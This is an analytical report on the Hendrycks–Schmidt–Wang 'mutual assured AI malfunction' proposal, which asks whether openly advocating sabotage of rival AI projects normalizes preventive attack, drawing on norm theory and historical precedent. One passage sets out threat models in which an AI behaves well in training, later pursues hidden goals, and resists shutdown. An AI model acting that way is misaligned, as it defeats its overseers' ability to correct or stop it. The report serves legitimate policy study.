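# Whether publicly advocating sabotage of rival AI projects normalizes preventive attack

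## The proposal to threaten rival AI projects, and the dispute about saying it aloud

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states. Any country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the idea in March 2025, and at least one other American author has since argued that Washington should study cyberattacks and even military strikes on Chinese AI data centres. Much of the criticism has been about whether such threats would work, but there is also the question of what happens when prominent people make them in public. Open advocacy might make it respectable to attack a country that has attacked nobody, and might give rival governments an argument for doing the same.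 It might also do some good, since AI projects are already easy to damage and the situation may be safer if everyone understands that danger.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

A state that builds superintelligence gives its rivals cause for alarm whether or not it keeps control of the system. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the system could undermine the rivals' security if the state controls it, and everyone's security if the state loses control.

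Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a state had sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers and kept control of them, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might eventually be able to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), analysts worry that the AI might do this by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that nothing gets through. Hendrycks and Khoja remark that Russia would take little comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. The threat could also be sudden, because a country a few months ahead might start what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, and come out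 with a lead that nobody could close.

There are doubts about all of this. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead quickly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at roughly human level across a wide variety of tasks, would not bring geopolitical dominance by itself, because a state would still need to apply it to something valuable at a tolerable cost. But a government might still act against a rival's project if it thought the weapons were likely enough.

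If the builder loses control of its AI, it hardly matters whose system it was, and even the builder's allies would have grounds for grave concern. Training rewards an AI for what it does and leaves its reasons largely unknown, so a system can behave well in training and pursue something else later. Rendall and colleagues stress that such a system could do harm without being hostile. It might consume resources that people need, and it would have reason to resist shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goals once switched off. How likely this is remains controversial. In a 2023 survey they cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least a 50 percent chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

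States have gone to war before because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. However, Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a similar gamble would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

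If dismissing superintelligence as science fiction helps to keep the peace, then anyone who persuades a government that it is near and decisive also removes a restraint on preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the research organisation RAND, sets out a framework of the variables that shape the risk of such a war. Discussing RAND's work on the subject, the newsletter *Import AI* answered the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It described this as a trap for people in AI policy, who have something to fear whether they inform officials fully or mostly keep quiet.

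### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were already well known when they wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. None of them spoke for the US government. The paper's part on deterrence, MAIM, mixes a forecast of what states will do with advice on how to manage it. The paper also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and making the American economy and armed forces more competitive.

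The argument rests on AI projects being vulnerable to attack. Frontier development relies on data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, on a fragile chip supply chain, and on companies whose security is, in Hendrycks and Khoja's word, "lax". So a state that cannot match a rival's project may still be able to sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the ways to act against a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, which the victim might mistake for an accident or never notice, and then open cyberattack. Physical strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary, come next, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. They call an assault on a rival's project, at any level, a "maiming attack". This report uses "sabotage" for the same range.

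Left alone, a standoff like this could go wrong quickly, and much of the proposal consists of measures to steady it:

- States should make the ladder clear to one another, so that a small intrusion does not look like the start of a war.
- They should build data centres away from cities. A strike would then kill fewer people and be less likely to set off a wider conflict (it would also, presumably, be easier to order).
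- They should avoid hardening their projects so heavily that rivals take it for a bid to escape the standoff.
- They should agree on ways to check what the other side is doing, such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of the proposal needs no new treaty, while more stable versions include verification and enforcement. Their clearest example of what should provoke a response is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation without human help.

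These measures depend on common knowledge. Washington and Beijing must both know, not just suspect, that Washington could disable a Chinese project. Each must also know that the other knows it, and so on. Otherwise, one of them may gamble on the other's ignorance. The case for speaking publicly starts from this requirement.

### Prevention, preemption and retaliation

A preemptive attack responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent. The usual example is June 1967, when Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian divisions stood in Sinai, although historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. A preventive attack uses force against a danger that may arise later, when no attack is under way or imminent. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is an example, since the reactor had not started up and Iraq had no bomb.

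By this test, sabotaging an unfinished superintelligence is preventive, but the advocates do not keep to the distinction. *Superintelligence Strategy* refers to preventive sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja write of "AI preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which was itself preventive in the strict sense. This may be more than loose wording, because they expect powerful states to see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". That threat is an imminent capability, whereas the older definition of preemption requires an imminent attack. They also hold that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Much of the later argument depends on whether to accept that step.

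MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), but it deters differently. Under MAD, each nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Both sides keep their weapons and threaten to punish their use, and if the threat works, nobody ever carries it out. Under MAIM, rivals act while the project is unfinished to make it fail. Strategists call the nuclear approach deterrence by punishment, and they call making an effort futile deterrence by denial. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise notes that retaliatory strikes are not MAIM's core mechanism. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this an advantage because the prospect of losing the project is discouraging even if the victim cannot identify the saboteur.

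This is also why MAIM raises a harder question about norms than MAD does. A government can rely on MAD and still hold that striking first is wrong, but MAIM requires someone to maintain that disabling another country's project in peacetime can be justified.

### The objection and the reply

A norm is a shared standard of what states may properly do. States that violate it face consequences such as protests, sanctions, lost allies or trouble at home. Normalization is the process by which an act once condemned comes to look like an ordinary option. Unrestricted submarine warfare is an example. Germany's use of it helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917, yet the US Navy ordered it against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Overton window is the range of policies a politician can back without looking like an extremist. It can widen while the international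 norm stays the same, so a senator might safely propose strikes that most foreign governments would still condemn.

The objection to public advocacy contains three independent claims. One, about legitimacy, is that when respected authors argue that sabotage can be justified, they weaken the condemnation that would otherwise follow an attack. A version of this worry appeared in China after Stokes published his report in August 2026. In *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the news site 观察者网 (Guancha) conceded that a think tank's report is not government policy, but held that bringing military strikes on Chinese data centres into public discussion was enough to poison the atmosphere. The article also quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, who said it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres over what China might one day do with them. His objection is to the bombing, and a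 person could share it without thinking that public discussion does harm.

A change in how people judge attacks would support the claim about legitimacy. Governments or lawyers who used to condemn attacks might start to excuse them, using the advocates' reasons, or readers in an experiment might grow more tolerant after seeing the arguments. Steady condemnation would count against the claim, as would a backlash in which states restate the old rule more firmly. Hendrycks and Khoja already expect part of this change, predicting that norms will become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" the creation of superintelligence, and they think this shift is right. But they attribute it to strategic realities, while according to the objection the advocates cause at least some of it.

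Another objection is that a government that hears Americans assert a right to disable dangerous AI projects may assert the same right against American ones. Some copying is part of the plan, since deterrence is only mutual if both sides make the threat. The objection therefore has to be about a worse kind of copying, such as a rival that claims the right to attack but leaves out the thresholds and inspections, or that applies it to ordinary AI companies. The best evidence would be official texts from Beijing or Moscow that make such a claim and trace it to the American argument. The case would be weaker if a government denounced the doctrine and then did not adopt it, or if similar plans existed before March 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja say that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is simply what cyber commands do.

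The remaining claim is that talk of sabotage shifts the Overton window by bringing options into policy debate that officials would not otherwise have considered. Stokes's proposal for CNAS may seem to be an example. He recommends that policymakers use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how the United States would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. According to Guancha, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*, his options ranged from diplomacy to preventive military strikes, and he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify them. He also warned that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. The French site Developpez.com put that warning at the start of its article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. The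 Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), mentions the strikes but not the warning.

Still, the report came nearly eighteen months after *Superintelligence Strategy* and may not have been prompted by it. AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime, and that alone might have raised the question. The idea was also older than 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* in 2023 for the signatories of an AI treaty to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. The claim would gain support if officials or legislators took up the option and credited the advocates, and lose support if officials reached it independently or studied it and turned it down.

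In reply, MAIM's supporters make two claims of their own. The more modest is that open discussion steadies expectations. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the motive and the means for sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, and that the alternative to a framework is "unstructured preemption", with each side guessing what the other will tolerate. If they are right, rivals should begin to discuss thresholds, accept some inspection and react to incidents with less alarm. If rivals instead read the discussion as a plan of attack, and hide and harden their projects, that would count against the claim. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, doubts that there is any obvious threshold to discuss.

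The bolder claim is that open threats deter governments from the most dangerous kinds of AI development by convincing them that sabotage would follow. The same RAND analyst thinks the threat is not credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Deterrence will also be hard to demonstrate, because a country that never starts an intelligence recursion may have feared sabotage, lacked the chips, or feared losing control of the result. A change of course soon after a warning would be stronger evidence, and records of why leaders changed course would be stronger still. But governments can make threats in private, so a defence of public advocacy also needs some evidence that the public statement achieved what a private one could not.

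## Whether the advocates describe sabotage, predict it or recommend it

The objection to public advocacy applies only if someone is advocating sabotage. Pointing out that data centres are easy to damage, or predicting that China will damage one, isn't advocacy. Hendrycks and colleagues do both in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but they also tell governments what to do, often in the same paragraph as a forecast.

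### Sorting the claims

The paper's main descriptive claim is that AI projects are vulnerable to spies, hackers and, in the worst case, missiles. Anyone can check this by looking at how companies build and guard their data centres, and it would stay true even if every government renounced sabotage.

The predictions are about what frightened governments will do, and their wording is less consistent. Hendrycks and colleagues revised the paper in April 2025, a month after releasing it, and its summary exists in two versions. In the version Hendrycks posted online at the release, countries that fear for their survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the other, which is probably later, they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The second version is milder because it predicts threats rather than attacks, and only against destabilizing projects.

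The authors' accounts of when the standoff begins also vary. According to the paper's summary, the world is "already approaching" something like the nuclear standoff. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written the same week, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. The authors can hardly have caused a standoff that already exists, but what prominent people say might help bring about one that is still to come.

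The advice is easier to spot. The authors want governments to spell out the escalation ladder, keep data centres away from cities and avoid fortifying them too heavily. They also want cyberattacks ready. A chart in the paper lists preparing them against AI data centres as a manageable technical task, alongside designing military drones and training AI systems to refuse harmful requests. In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt address one country in particular: "the U.S. must make clear" that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation", and it should expand its capacity for cyberattack and watch foreign AI programmes more closely. (Retaliation is an odd word here, because the rival has not attacked anyone.)

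Hendrycks and Schmidt went well beyond forecasting by asking the government to turn their prediction into a threat. A researcher who says that the United States would not tolerate a Chinese superintelligence is making a prediction, which may be right or wrong. The same statement from the president would be a threat, and Beijing might change its plans because of it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's advocacy arm, gave the same advice to the White House, which had asked the public for ideas on its AI Action Plan. The fund's submission, which it describes in *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*, recommends offensive cyber capabilities that would "credibly deter rivals" from high-risk AI development. In the fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, its executive director, Varun Krovi, called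 the paper "a call to action" and not a theoretical exercise.

Most of this is advice to prepare an attack and threaten it, in the hope of never carrying it out. But Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the attack itself. They write that if a rival began an intelligence recursion, "disruption would clearly be warranted", and they call for norms to become more accepting of such attacks.

None of the advocates recommends bombing. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless". He would rather disable the power plant that supplies a data centre, and he wants the United States to develop cyberattacks against both. The objection is therefore fair to his position only if it is about hacking data centres and power plants.

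Hendrycks said in the interview that he had published because he thought AI might become much more prominent within months, and he wanted there to be "at least something lying around" when officials began to ask what to do. The week before, he had spent time in Washington explaining the paper, including in the Eisenhower building, where many White House staff work. "I think the main thing is socializing it," he told Frazier and colleagues, so that people would understand the idea before they needed it. The economist Milton Friedman described his own profession in much the same way, saying that a crisis forces change and that what politicians then do depends on the ideas lying around. Hendrycks's effort was advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word, but he was advocating MAIM as a whole, including its inspections and restraint, to replace a plan he thought was more dangerous.

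### The warning against an American project

That plan was a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, in which the United States would extend its lead, build the system first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals would sabotage it. They say that satellites would find the data centres, that many researchers at American AI companies have family in rival countries, and that many others would fail to get a security clearance. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the United States is "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence, which could read most of what goes on at the leading companies through an undiscovered flaw in Slack. He doesn't think it is worth trying to secure the companies against a superpower, because it would take years, they would lose many of their staff, and he thinks it would make the standoff less stable.

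American projects are therefore targets too. In Time, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond much as Washington would if the United States came close to a self-improving superintelligence. They don't urge China to attack, but they advise Americans not to fortify their projects, which in effect leaves China able to attack them. So they aren't claiming a right to sabotage for the United States alone.

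### Why the forecast does not settle the advice

A person can agree that sabotage is likely and still think that governments should try to prevent it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Oscar Delaney separates the question of whether sabotage will happen from whether it should. He calls the claim that threats and attacks will stop any country from building superintelligence alone "descriptive MAIM". He uses "normative MAIM" for the claim that the safest likely route is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that well-meaning people should therefore try to bring this about.

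For simplicity, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though he thinks the same logic would apply with the roles reversed. His forecast has three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

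Delaney considers these about 70, 60 and 60 percent likely. He expects China's awareness of AI to grow a great deal, but thinks its leaders may struggle to take the more futuristic talk of total dominance seriously. The strategic case for sabotage seems strong to him, although he thinks any government would find it psychologically hard to start. He also thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, and that Americans would very much want to avoid a major war.

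Each of Delaney's later figures assumes that the earlier premises hold, so he can multiply 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 to get about 0.25. He therefore thinks descriptive MAIM is more likely to be false than true. He describes the 25 percent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but his premise that China will attack already includes that delay, and the chance of getting that far is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and Washington then gives way. That leaves about a 17 percent chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is presumably the outcome that would lead to the worst wars. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them would change the results considerably.

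Even if the forecast were certain, it would not settle what to do. Delaney compares a standoff that ends in nuclear war, a standoff that leads to a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't stop. How good the slowdown is depends on the chance of solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) with the extra time, and on how much one values a future shared with China. How good the race is depends on the chance of solving alignment without that time, and on how much one values a future that the United States dominates.

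An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of solving alignment is 50 percent with a slowdown and 30 percent in a race, and that a good future is worth 1, while nuclear war and a failure of alignment are each worth 0. The standoff is then better than the race if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below 40 percent. But if someone thinks a future shared with China is worth only 0.7, the limit falls to about 14 percent. So two people could agree on every fact about Chinese intentions and still disagree about whether to encourage the standoff.

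They would also want opposite policies. According to Delaney, someone who prefers the standoff might put data centres in remote places, stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, make China more worried about a race and draw up war plans for halting a rival's AI. Someone who prefers an American race might harden the data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation for any sabotage. They could all support research on verification, which would help enforce an agreement if governments ever wanted one.

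If MAIM were certain to arrive, it would need little promotion. Someone who accepts the normative claim but gives MAIM a one-in-four chance of arriving therefore has much more reason to persuade people.

### Whether a forecast of attack can cause one

One early reader of *Superintelligence Strategy* admired its candour but complained that it kept presenting things its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing that they were a good idea. The reader thought the paper was trying too hard to become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined that term in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

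A forecast of sabotage could work in a similar way, but it would take more steps. Officials would have to hear the forecast and come to believe something they hadn't before, perhaps that superintelligence would be decisive or that the other side would attack over it. They would then have to act on that belief, perhaps by planting malicious code in foreign data centres or hiding their own data centres. The rival would have to notice, take this as evidence of hostile plans, and begin to prepare as well. In a crisis, both governments would have attacks ready and a reason to fear waiting, and one of them might attack first.

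If officials believed all this before the paper came out, the forecast changes nobody's mind, so it would not have caused any preparations or attack that might still follow. However, the officials must already have held both beliefs. A general might be sure that superintelligence would decide the next war and never have considered sabotage as a response.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn Washington that rivals would sabotage an American Manhattan Project, and they hope that Washington will therefore not start one. If the warning works, there will be no project to sabotage. But they can't choose who reads the paper. It may persuade a government that is considering building superintelligence to hold back, and also lead a government that fears a rival's project to prepare cyberattacks. The United States and China could each be considering a project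 while fearing the other's.

### Whether officials need prompting

Hendrycks and Khoja write that spies "do not need much excuse" to watch a rival's AI development, and that cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres, since such work is routine for them. They add that many American security analysts already understand the strategic importance of AI, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They were replying to critics who doubted that governments would see the danger in time, but their argument would also answer the charge of self-fulfilling prophecy, because governments that are already alert would not need a published prediction to start preparing attacks.

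The part about routine preparation is convincing. In February 2024, a year before the paper appeared, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. That preparation didn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. But the decision to launch an attack usually belongs to a political leader rather than the cyber command that prepared it, and that leader may know much less about AI than the analysts do and be easier to influence.

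The part about China is weaker because Hendrycks and Khoja assume what they need to support with evidence. Six months earlier, Hendrycks was more cautious, telling Frazier and colleagues that he was "describing where the world might be at later" and that he didn't think the idea had been on China's radar. He may have changed his mind as AI became more prominent, and an analyst can be alert to the stakes without having heard of MAIM. Still, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He also lists making China more concerned about a race among the policies that would help MAIM, which suggests he thinks China still needs some persuading.

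Some American officials were also unconvinced. Hendrycks said in the interview that the White House was generally well informed about AI, and that many key people on the previous administration's National Security Council broadly shared the view that very powerful AI might arrive this decade. He said Congress was further behind, and some people in the security establishment dismissed AI as hype. The forecast could have told the Security Council staff little new about the stakes, but it might have changed minds in Congress. Hendrycks also expected more decision makers to adopt his view as AI advanced, with or without his help.

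The answer also undercuts some of the advice. If cyber commands were already preparing attacks on AI data centres, the government hardly needed an advocacy group to recommend them. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that the agencies were doing too little, or aiming at the wrong things, but then prompting does make a difference and the objection applies again. Their answer is easier to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. Spy agencies may prepare sabotage without being asked, but they are unlikely to publish an escalation ladder or invite foreign inspectors into a data centre unless somebody persuades a government to make them.

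## How public argument could make preventive attack acceptable

Disabling a foreign data centre can become acceptable policy only if people outside the cyber command planning the attack hear the case for it and some of them accept it. Secret preparations don't change anyone's view of what states may do. If public advocacy makes such attacks acceptable, it probably does so in stages: a respected speaker states the idea, other people repeat it, officials plan around it, a government declares it as policy, and other states tolerate it when someone acts on it.

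The chain can break at any point. Think tanks repeat many ideas that officials never plan for. A government can also declare a doctrine that much of the world continues to reject, as the United States did in 2002 when it claimed a right to attack threats that were still emerging.

### How a norm spreads, and how states dispute one

The usual account of how norms spread between states is the "life cycle" that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). It begins with "norm entrepreneurs", who try to persuade governments to see a practice differently. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman whose campaign for wounded soldiers led to the Red Cross. If the campaigners persuade enough governments, a cascade follows, in which others adopt the norm largely because they want to look respectable.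 Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at about a third of all states, provided these include the states whose cooperation is essential. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fit the description of norm entrepreneurs fairly well. They have an organisation behind them, a memorable name for their idea and access to officials. But their campaign has barely started when measured against the threshold of a third of United Nations members, which would be about 65 governments. For a norm about superintelligence, the indispensable ones surely include the United States and China.

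The life cycle also fits this case awkwardly, because Finnemore and Sikkink mostly studied reforms such as votes for women and limits on how armies fight. The advocates of MAIM want a new restraint (no country should race to superintelligence alone), but they also want to relax an old one so that other countries can enforce the new one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by researchers at MIRI, shows how easily the two combine. It describes a world in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, or otherwise retaliate against "norm-violating AI development". A country that sabotages a dangerous AI project would then be something like a policeman acting against an offender.

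A government could accept limits on AI development and still oppose enforcing them through sabotage or attack. Many governments that didn't want Iran to have a nuclear weapon condemned the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025.

In later work on how governments dispute existing norms, Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about whether a norm is valid at all from disputes about how it applies to a particular case. They think disputes about validity do more damage. Hendrycks and Khoja are disputing how the norm against aggression applies. They argue that sabotaging a bid for total dominance isn't aggression, not that aggression is acceptable. This is somewhat reassuring, but an exception can expand until the norm prohibits very little.

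### Two American challenges after 2001

One political scientist has compared two attempts by the United States to reinterpret established norms during its campaign against terrorism. The government wanted to widen the right of self-defence so that it could attack states that sheltered terrorists, and to narrow the ban on torture so that it could interrogate prisoners more harshly. The same administration made both attempts at about the same time and only one succeeded, so American power alone can't explain the difference.

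The researcher gathered official statements from news reports, speeches and United Nations debates, and coded the reasons officials gave, such as practical results, their country's good character, principle or precedent. The researcher then examined other states' reactions, separating America's close partners (the Europeans, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Israel) from everyone else. The researcher counted a new interpretation as accepted if at least a third of states went along with it, including the critical ones, which for security questions were the five permanent members of the Security Council.

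The argument about self-defence began well before 2001. In April 1986 a bomb in a Berlin discotheque killed three people. Ronald Reagan responded ten days later by bombing Libya, and called the raid self-defence. France and Spain refused to let the American aircraft fly over their territory, and 79 states voted for a General Assembly resolution condemning the raid. In 1998, after al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies in East Africa, Bill Clinton fired missiles at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan. This time most of America's partners supported him or kept quiet, though Russia, China and the Arab League objected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, almost every government accepted that the United States could use force against the Taliban for harbouring al-Qaeda. Only Iraq, Iran, Sudan, Malaysia and Cuba openly opposed it.

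The Bush administration at first kept its new interpretation of the ban on torture secret. Leaks in 2004 and 2005 forced it to explain itself. Its partners accepted its assurances for a while because they trusted the United States, but stopped as more came out. Spain suspended extraditions, and the Dutch told their soldiers not to hand over Afghan captives. The administration began to defend its methods more openly, arguing that they prevented attacks, but Barack Obama repudiated its legal opinions soon after he took office. Other states and American critics reaffirmed the norm against torture, and it became clearer than before, although some scholars had feared that American practice would destroy it.

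According to the researcher, the United States succeeded with its self-defence claim for two reasons. It made the claim openly, as a rule that anyone could use, and the attacks had persuaded other governments that they shared the problem and that force would help. On torture, the United States wanted a quiet exception for itself, and it gave up once its allies turned against it.

Two cases are too few to show which of these causes mattered most, and the researcher does not claim that the arguments alone produced the outcome. Reagan had made much the same argument as Bush, without success. The main change in between was the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Advocates of sabotage might likewise persuade few governments for years, until a frightening AI incident makes governments willing to listen. The advocates would have supplied the argument, but the incident would have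 caused the change of mind.

The finding about openness supports the objection more directly. MAIM resembles the challenge that succeeded because it is a public claim, it applies to every state and its defenders justify it by its results. A secret sabotage programme would more closely resemble the challenge that failed, and would probably leave the norm unchanged. The finding about partners suggests that Britain, Germany and Japan may matter more than China to whether the United States could attack an AI project without much political damage.

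But even in 2001 the change was limited, because governments were accepting a response to an attack that had already happened. When the United States told the Security Council that it might need to act against other organisations and states, many governments refused to accept this, and even Britain would not apply the argument beyond Afghanistan. Nothing in that episode shows states accepting an attack on a country because of what it might build.

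### "Self-defense" or "unilateral and coercive"

The passage in the advocates' writing that best supports the objection is in Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 essay. They write that as national security experts come to understand superintelligence, "norms should shift" toward greater acceptance of sabotage.

The word "should" is ambiguous here. In the passage's heading, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will adapt, so they may also mean "should" as a prediction, as in "the train should be here by six". But they plainly welcome the change. They say that states will then have no difficulty justifying sabotage to other governments and to their own citizens, and they offer this as an answer to critics who think the plan won't work. They see the change that critics of public advocacy fear as one of the things that would make deterrence possible.

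The passage expresses a hope that people's standards will change, but it isn't evidence that they have. It compares the change to the acceptance of mutual assured destruction (MAD), which would have sounded absurd in 1930, although MAD never required anyone to approve of striking first.

In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, who had objected that threatening to sabotage a superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that threatening sabotage is a proportionate way to keep some balance of power.

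RAND's description of the threat as unilateral and coercive is literally correct. A state can make the threat without anyone's permission, and it does so to stop a rival from doing something. But a country that fights off an invasion alone also acts unilaterally and coercively, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the two adjectives don't amount to a charge of aggression. They still need to show that the rival has done something that entitles others to use force.

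Whether sabotage can be called self-defence depends on the rival. If a government announces that it will build superintelligence and use it to disarm everyone else, it has threatened other states, and the case for calling sabotage self-defence is fairly good. But sabotaging a company that is training a better model to sell, and whose government has said nothing about dominating anyone, would hit people who had threatened nobody. The two projects might look the same from outside, with similar chips in similar buildings, so a frightened government would have to guess which kind it faced.

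The other justification for sabotage, that the rival might lose control of its AI, does not depend on the rival's intentions. Destroying such a project would be more like breaching a neighbour's unsafe dam before it bursts than like resisting an attacker. But the saboteur would have to show that the rival was about to lose control, and experts disagree about that.

Their appeal to the balance of power also has a long history. Eighteenth-century rulers could openly cite the balance as a reason for war, which a modern government would find much harder. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, treats norms as the reasons a government can convincingly give to others. He argues that when states stopped accepting war as a way to settle disputes, governments kept fighting but began to describe the fighting differently. He cites figures showing that states declared war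 in about 65 percent of nineteenth-century wars and, depending on the count, in very few or none after 1945. Since then, 47 percent of the participants in wars have sought the Security Council's authorisation, notified the United Nations that they were acting in self-defence, or both.

Hendrycks and Khoja seem to be doing what O'Mahoney calls reframing when they present an argument about the balance of power as one about self-defence. They may be sincere. Self-defence is the most persuasive reason available, so invoking it may help make sabotage respectable. But a government that pleads self-defence also invites other governments to ask what attack it was defending itself against, a question that a king who wanted to preserve the balance of power never had to answer.

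### The airstrike proposal of 2023

Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, gives some idea of how the reception of such proposals has changed. It appeared shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little. He wanted every large computing cluster shut down, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and an international agreement to stop the work from moving elsewhere. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to bomb the cluster, and should fear it more than a war.

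Press coverage focused on the proposal to bomb data centres. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons, which misstated his call for nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Data Center Dynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* presented the proposal to the data centre industry, mostly by quoting it. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, people in the room laughed.

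Sympathetic readers weren't sure what he had proposed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought he wanted an enforceable international treaty. Another replied that his proposal went considerably further, because it included attacking countries that had never signed.

The proposal of March 2025 had a much politer reception, although it too included strikes on data centres. None of the four responses cited here treated it as an outrage. A critic writing for AI Frontiers called MAIM "a compelling framework" before explaining why a rival's activities would be hard to observe. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, called it "useful and thought-provoking". Peter Wildeford was sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, but about whether sabotage would be effective. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new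 AI cold war* explained the idea to a general readership in neutral terms and mentioned the risk of strikes by one of the rivals.

It would be easy to conclude that the Overton window had moved in those two years. But the two proposals differed in several other ways, any of which might explain the milder response:

- Yudkowsky was known mainly for warning that AI would kill everyone, while Schmidt had run Google and chaired a national commission on AI and security.
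- Yudkowsky made the airstrike the test of whether governments were serious. Hendrycks and his co-authors put it near the top of a long ladder and said that it was probably unnecessary.
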